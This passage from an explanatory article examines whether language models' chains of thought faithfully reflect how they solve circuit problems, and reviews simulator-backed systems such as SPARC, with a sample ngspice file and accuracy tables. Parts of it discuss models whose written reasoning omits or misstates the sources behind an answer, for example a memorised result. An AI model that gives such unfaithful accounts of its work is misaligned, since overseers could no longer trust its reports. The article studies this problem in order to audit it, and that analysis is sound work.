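A model's failure to mention a netlist is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Visible answers often omit things that changed them, and a model has little reason to comment on a netlist that helps. The omission is stronger evidence when the full chain of thought is available, the circuit is complicated and the question has no diagram, because a model that needed to work through the netlist should then have mentioned connections or node names in its reasoning. GPT-4o's failure to mention the netlist in problem 121 is weaker evidence, because it had a diagram too.

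When a model cites the netlist in its chain of thought, that is also weak evidence that it used the netlist. It may have copied the phrase from a worked example, or checked the netlist only after settling on an answer. A specific citation is stronger evidence than a general one, especially if it gives a detail that the diagram doesn't show and that the next equation depends on.

Equations that contradict the netlist support a firmer conclusion. If a solution puts N1 at +80 V when V1's line in the netlist makes it −80 V, the model did not use the netlist correctly, whatever it wrote about where its values came from. It may have misread the netlist rather than ignored it.

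A solution that never mentions the netlist can still be faithful. If GPT-4o took the circuit from the diagram, its explanation left out nothing that affected the answer. Skelic and colleagues' remark about GPT-4o is therefore not, by itself, a reason to distrust chains of thought. The stronger reason is that a reader couldn't tell from the text whether the circuit came from the diagram or the netlist.

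### How far to trust a chain of thought

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its answer. They want explanations to be logically sound, to disclose the relevant causes and to affect the conclusion. If replacing a statement with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the statement doesn't belong in the explanation. GPT-4o's remark about virtual ground would fail that test. They recommend checks such as activation patching before anyone relies on a chain of thought in medicine or law.

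Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought may be closer to "mumblings" that help a model retrieve an answer. His group replaced the correct reasoning in a model's chains with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training for reasoning models rewards faithful chains.

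Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismisses some of the earlier criticism as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. Many of the experiments on individual steps did use small models, and the critics accept that their findings may not carry over to the newest ones. But Bubeck supported his view by citing a published chain of thought behind a mathematical proof, and the text OpenAI released was a rewritten summary, so outsiders can't test whether the original reasoning was faithful.

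METR takes a position between these. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and asks whether the model needed it for the task. In this view, a chain can be a poor account of a model's motives or sources and still show most of the work on a problem the model couldn't solve without writing out the steps. The experiments fit this view fairly well, since chains were least reliable when a model could adopt a suggested answer and most informative when it had to calculate.

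A reader can avoid much of this dispute for a single circuit problem by checking the equations against the netlist. The dispute matters more for predicting how the model will handle the next problem. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust these systems. A model that solved problem 46 by remembering the MIT course could write a solution that agreed with the netlist in every line, and still give the same answer, 3,249 watts, after someone reversed V1.

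## Systems that hand the netlist to a circuit simulator

A circuit simulator computes its answer from the circuit in its input file, not from memory of the MIT course, so it would not repeat 3,249 watts after someone reversed V1. Several research teams have therefore built systems in which a language model prepares the input file and a simulator solves the equations. These systems are much more accurate than the same models working alone, but the model can still make mistakes when it prepares the file or reads the output.

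### From netlist to simulation file

Sadia and colleagues' system, SPARC, takes a diagram, a netlist and a question as input. A rule-based program converts the netlist into a basic file for the simulator ngspice, so a language model doesn't have to interpret the connections to create the file. Where the netlist gives no value for a component, the program inserts a placeholder, typically 1.

A model called the planner then decides how many simulations the question needs. If the question is what happens to a current when R5 doubles, for example, the planner requests one simulation for each value of R5. Three other model agents edit separate parts of the file. One sets the component values, one chooses the type of analysis, and one chooses which voltages and currents to report. If ngspice returns an error, another agent identifies the part that caused it and sends only that part back for repair.

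For problem 46, the finished file would look roughly like this:

```
* Problem 46
V1 0 N1 80
V2 N2 N4 100
V3 N3 0 40
R1 N1 N2 2
R2 N2 N3 12
R3 N4 0 4
.op
.print op V(N2) V(N4)
.end
```

The six component lines are the netlist with the question's values added. The next two lines are commands to find the steady-state solution and output the voltages at N2 and N4, which are −14 and −114 V. A final agent reads the output, the question and the diagram, and uses a calculator to get 114²/4 = 3,249 watts. If the nodes on V1's line were swapped, the simulator would give −18 V at N4 instead.

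The simulator doesn't check whether the file describes the intended circuit. If the agent that sets values didn't replace R3's placeholder, ngspice would solve a circuit with a 1-ohm R3 and report −60 V at N4, with no error message.

### SPARC's results

Given the diagram and the netlist, GPT-5.1 answered 46.2% of the textbook-style CktBench questions correctly by chain of thought and 83.1% in SPARC. GPT-4o rose from 43.2% to 80.8% on CktBench. On NetQ, GPT-5.1 rose from 52.5% to 81.4%, but CktBench is the fairer test because the NetQ answers came from simulations.

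Exact arithmetic alone doesn't explain the improvement. When GPT-5.1 wrote Python code to derive and solve the equations, it scored only 45.5% on CktBench and 8.0% on NetQ. Some of those programs may have failed to run, but the result suggests that models benefit from not having to derive the equations. GPT-5.1 was also unreliable at writing a complete simulation file in one step. Only 26.0% of the files it wrote this way for CktBench ran, compared with 97.9% in SPARC.

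SPARC's accuracy on CktBench fell from 83.1% to 65.3% when a vision model extracted the netlists from the diagrams. On NetQ it fell to 50.7%. This sensitivity to extraction is a serious practical weakness, but also good evidence that SPARC's answers depend on the netlist. The same change lowered GPT-5.1's CktBench score by only about two points when it worked without the simulator.

SPARC's answers also depend on the diagram. Removing it from the input lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy to 78.2% on CktBench and 67.9% on NetQ. The diagram may help the final agent work out which component or direction a question refers to.

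### Checking a model's answer by simulation

Chen and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, use the simulator to check a solution the model has already written. After Gemini 2.5 Pro solves a problem from its text description of the diagram, it converts the description into an ngspice file. A program then compares the simulator's answer with Gemini's. If they disagree, Gemini tries again. If they still disagree, a person corrects the description or comments on the solution.

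| Stage | Correct answers out of 83 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 66 | 79.5% |
| With improved reading of diagrams | 71 | 85.5% |
| With simulation and a second attempt | 76 | 91.6% |
| With human corrections | 81 | 97.6% |

The final five correct answers needed human help, so the automated system alone reached 91.6% accuracy. The simulator could check only 66 of the 83 problems. The other 17 had no diagram, for instance, or asked for a formula without giving component values, and Gemini solved all of them.

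On the first attempt, the simulation results differed from 11 of Gemini's 12 wrong answers. They also differed from two correct answers because Gemini had written faulty simulation files. The simulation matched the remaining wrong answer because both were based on the same misreading of the diagram.

This was more common with problems from a second textbook. Accuracy on 43 of them rose from 58.1% to 83.7%, again with some human help. In all seven remaining failures, Gemini's answer matched the simulator's, but both were for a misread circuit. Comparing the two answers tests whether Gemini correctly solved the circuit in the description, but not whether the description matches the diagram.

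Agreement between the model's answer and the simulator's is still useful evidence that the solution used the description. If Gemini described problem 46 correctly but then solved the similar textbook circuit, it would get 676 watts and the simulator would get 3,249. If both got 3,249 watts, this kind of substitution would be unlikely.

When the unknown in a problem is a component's value, Chen and colleagues put Gemini's answer into the netlist and check whether the simulation reproduces the voltages or currents given in the question. This check is useful in an example from the SPARC paper, where a 12-volt AC source at 200 radians per second drives a 6-ohm resistor and an inductor. The voltage across the inductor is 6√2 (about 8.5) volts, and the task is to find the inductance.

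SPARC's value-setting agent calculated the inductance itself and put 15 millihenries in the file, but the formulas in the example give 30. With 15 millihenries, the simulated voltage across the inductor would be about 5.4 volts, so comparing it with the 8.5 volts in the question would reveal the error. Without that comparison, the simulator would correctly solve a circuit with the wrong inductance.

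### The circuit description and the simulation results

In *MAPS*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the circuit description and the simulation results each contribute. They trained a vision model to convert diagrams of resistor circuits into simulation files. They then gave GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, each question with its diagram, simulation file and simulation results. This raised its accuracy on 79 textbook problems from 7.6% to 32.9%.

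The researchers then removed parts of this information on a random sample of 20 problems.

| Given to GPT-4V with the question and diagram | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Circuit description and simulation results | 11 |
| Simulation results only | 9 |
| Circuit description only | 3 |
| Circuit description only, with Python for calculations | 3 |

The simulation results made by far the larger difference. Zhu and colleagues argue that the description is also vital, but it accounts for only two problems here, which could easily be chance. The description-only result is more informative, because GPT-4V had a netlist-like description of each circuit and still solved only three problems, even when it could write programs to do the calculations.

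Many of the descriptions were wrong. In a separate test on real diagrams with printed values, only 53.3% of the vision model's files simulated the same as the correct files. But these errors can't explain the difference between 3 and 11 correct answers, because the simulator worked from the same descriptions. GPT-4V must have used the descriptions poorly even when they were good enough for the simulator to produce useful results.

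Better models may have less to gain from a simulator. Knievel and colleagues added simulated voltages and currents to their tutoring system, AITEE, which already gave models relevant lecture material and a correct description of the circuit. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 85% to 92% of the available points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 96%.

### Correct output, wrong answer

Sadia and colleagues assigned each of SPARC's wrong answers to one main cause. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with each cause.

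| Cause | CktBench | NetQ |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading correct simulator output | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Wrong component values or other edits to the circuit | 21.1 | 19.6 |
| Wrong type of analysis | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| Repairs that undid correct edits | 16.2 | 4.3 |
| Limits of the simulator's component models | 10.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong choice of simulations | 5.6 | 8.7 |

The most common cause was misreading correct output. In one case, the simulation gave positive voltages at both the input and the output, which showed that the circuit did not invert the signal. The model still concluded that the output was inverted.

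A model can easily make such mistakes with signs. SPICE counts the current through a voltage source as positive when it flows through the source from the positive terminal to the negative one. In problem 46, V1 supplies 33 amperes, so the simulator would list its current as −33. A model that copied this number when asked how much current V1 supplies would get the sign wrong. Knievel and colleagues attribute some of AITEE's remaining errors to a similar mismatch between the current directions defined in the netlist and in the question.

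Some questions also require reasoning that the simulator doesn't do. One SPARC example asks when a transistor leaves its normal operating range after a switch opens. The simulation supplied the starting voltage, and the final agent chose a formula and calculated 42.4 milliseconds. That wasn't one of the options, so the agent picked the closest, 50 milliseconds. The calculator did the arithmetic correctly, but neither it nor the simulator checked whether the formula was right for the circuit.

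Moving more of the calculation into the simulation file would help. SPARC can already have ngspice calculate quantities such as the difference between two node voltages. In problem 46, the file could include the formula for R3's power, so the final agent would only have to copy the result. An agent might still write N2 instead of N4 in the formula, but a reader could find that mistake in the file.

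### What a reader can audit

Sadia and colleagues call SPARC's correct answers verifiable because they are based on simulations. Several things are easier to check in a simulation record than in a free-form chain of thought.

| What the reader wants to check | Simulation record | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit the system solved | The file lists every connection | The reader may have to infer it from the equations |
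| Which values it used | The file lists them, including placeholders | The text may leave some out |
| Whether the solution fits that circuit | Running the file again tests this | The reader has to check the algebra |
| Whether it was the circuit in the question | The reader has to compare the file with a trusted netlist or the diagram | The reader has to make the same comparison using the text |
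| How the numbers led to the final answer | The output doesn't show this, so the reader has to check the model's last steps | The text gives an account, which may not be faithful |

The record is particularly good evidence that the netlist affected the simulation. A reader can follow V1's line from the netlist to the file, reverse it and run the simulation again. With only a chain of thought, the same test would require running the model repeatedly.

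A program could compare the connections in the file with those in the netlist, but some differences are legitimate. For example, to find the equivalent resistance between two terminals, SPARC's planner specifies switching off the independent sources and adding a test source. The reader then has to judge whether the edits suit the question.

The record also doesn't show that the model's explanation describes the computation behind its answer. In Chen and colleagues' system, the written solution and the simulation are separate calculations, so the simulation is not a record of the steps in the written solution. In one published example, a switch opens in an op-amp circuit and a capacitor charges. The written solution treats the open switch as a complete break and gives a final voltage of 10 volts. The simulation file represents the open switch as a 1-megohm resistor, which would make the final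 voltage about 9.90 volts, a difference too small to matter here.

Chen and colleagues therefore checked the written reasoning by hand. They report that none of their system's correct answers came from a faulty derivation, whereas some of GPT-4o's accepted answers in CIRCUIT did. The manual check supports their claim about the reasoning, which matching final answers could not support.

A simulation log doesn't guarantee that the final answer depends on the simulation either. SPARC instructs its final agent to treat the ngspice output as the main source of truth, but the agent also sees the diagram and could recall a familiar circuit. In MAPS, if the simulation fails, GPT-4V answers without simulation results. If a log for problem 46 puts N4 at −114 V, a reader can see that an answer of 676 watts doesn't follow from the simulation. The same log would support an answer of 3,249 watts even if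 the model had remembered it from the MIT course.
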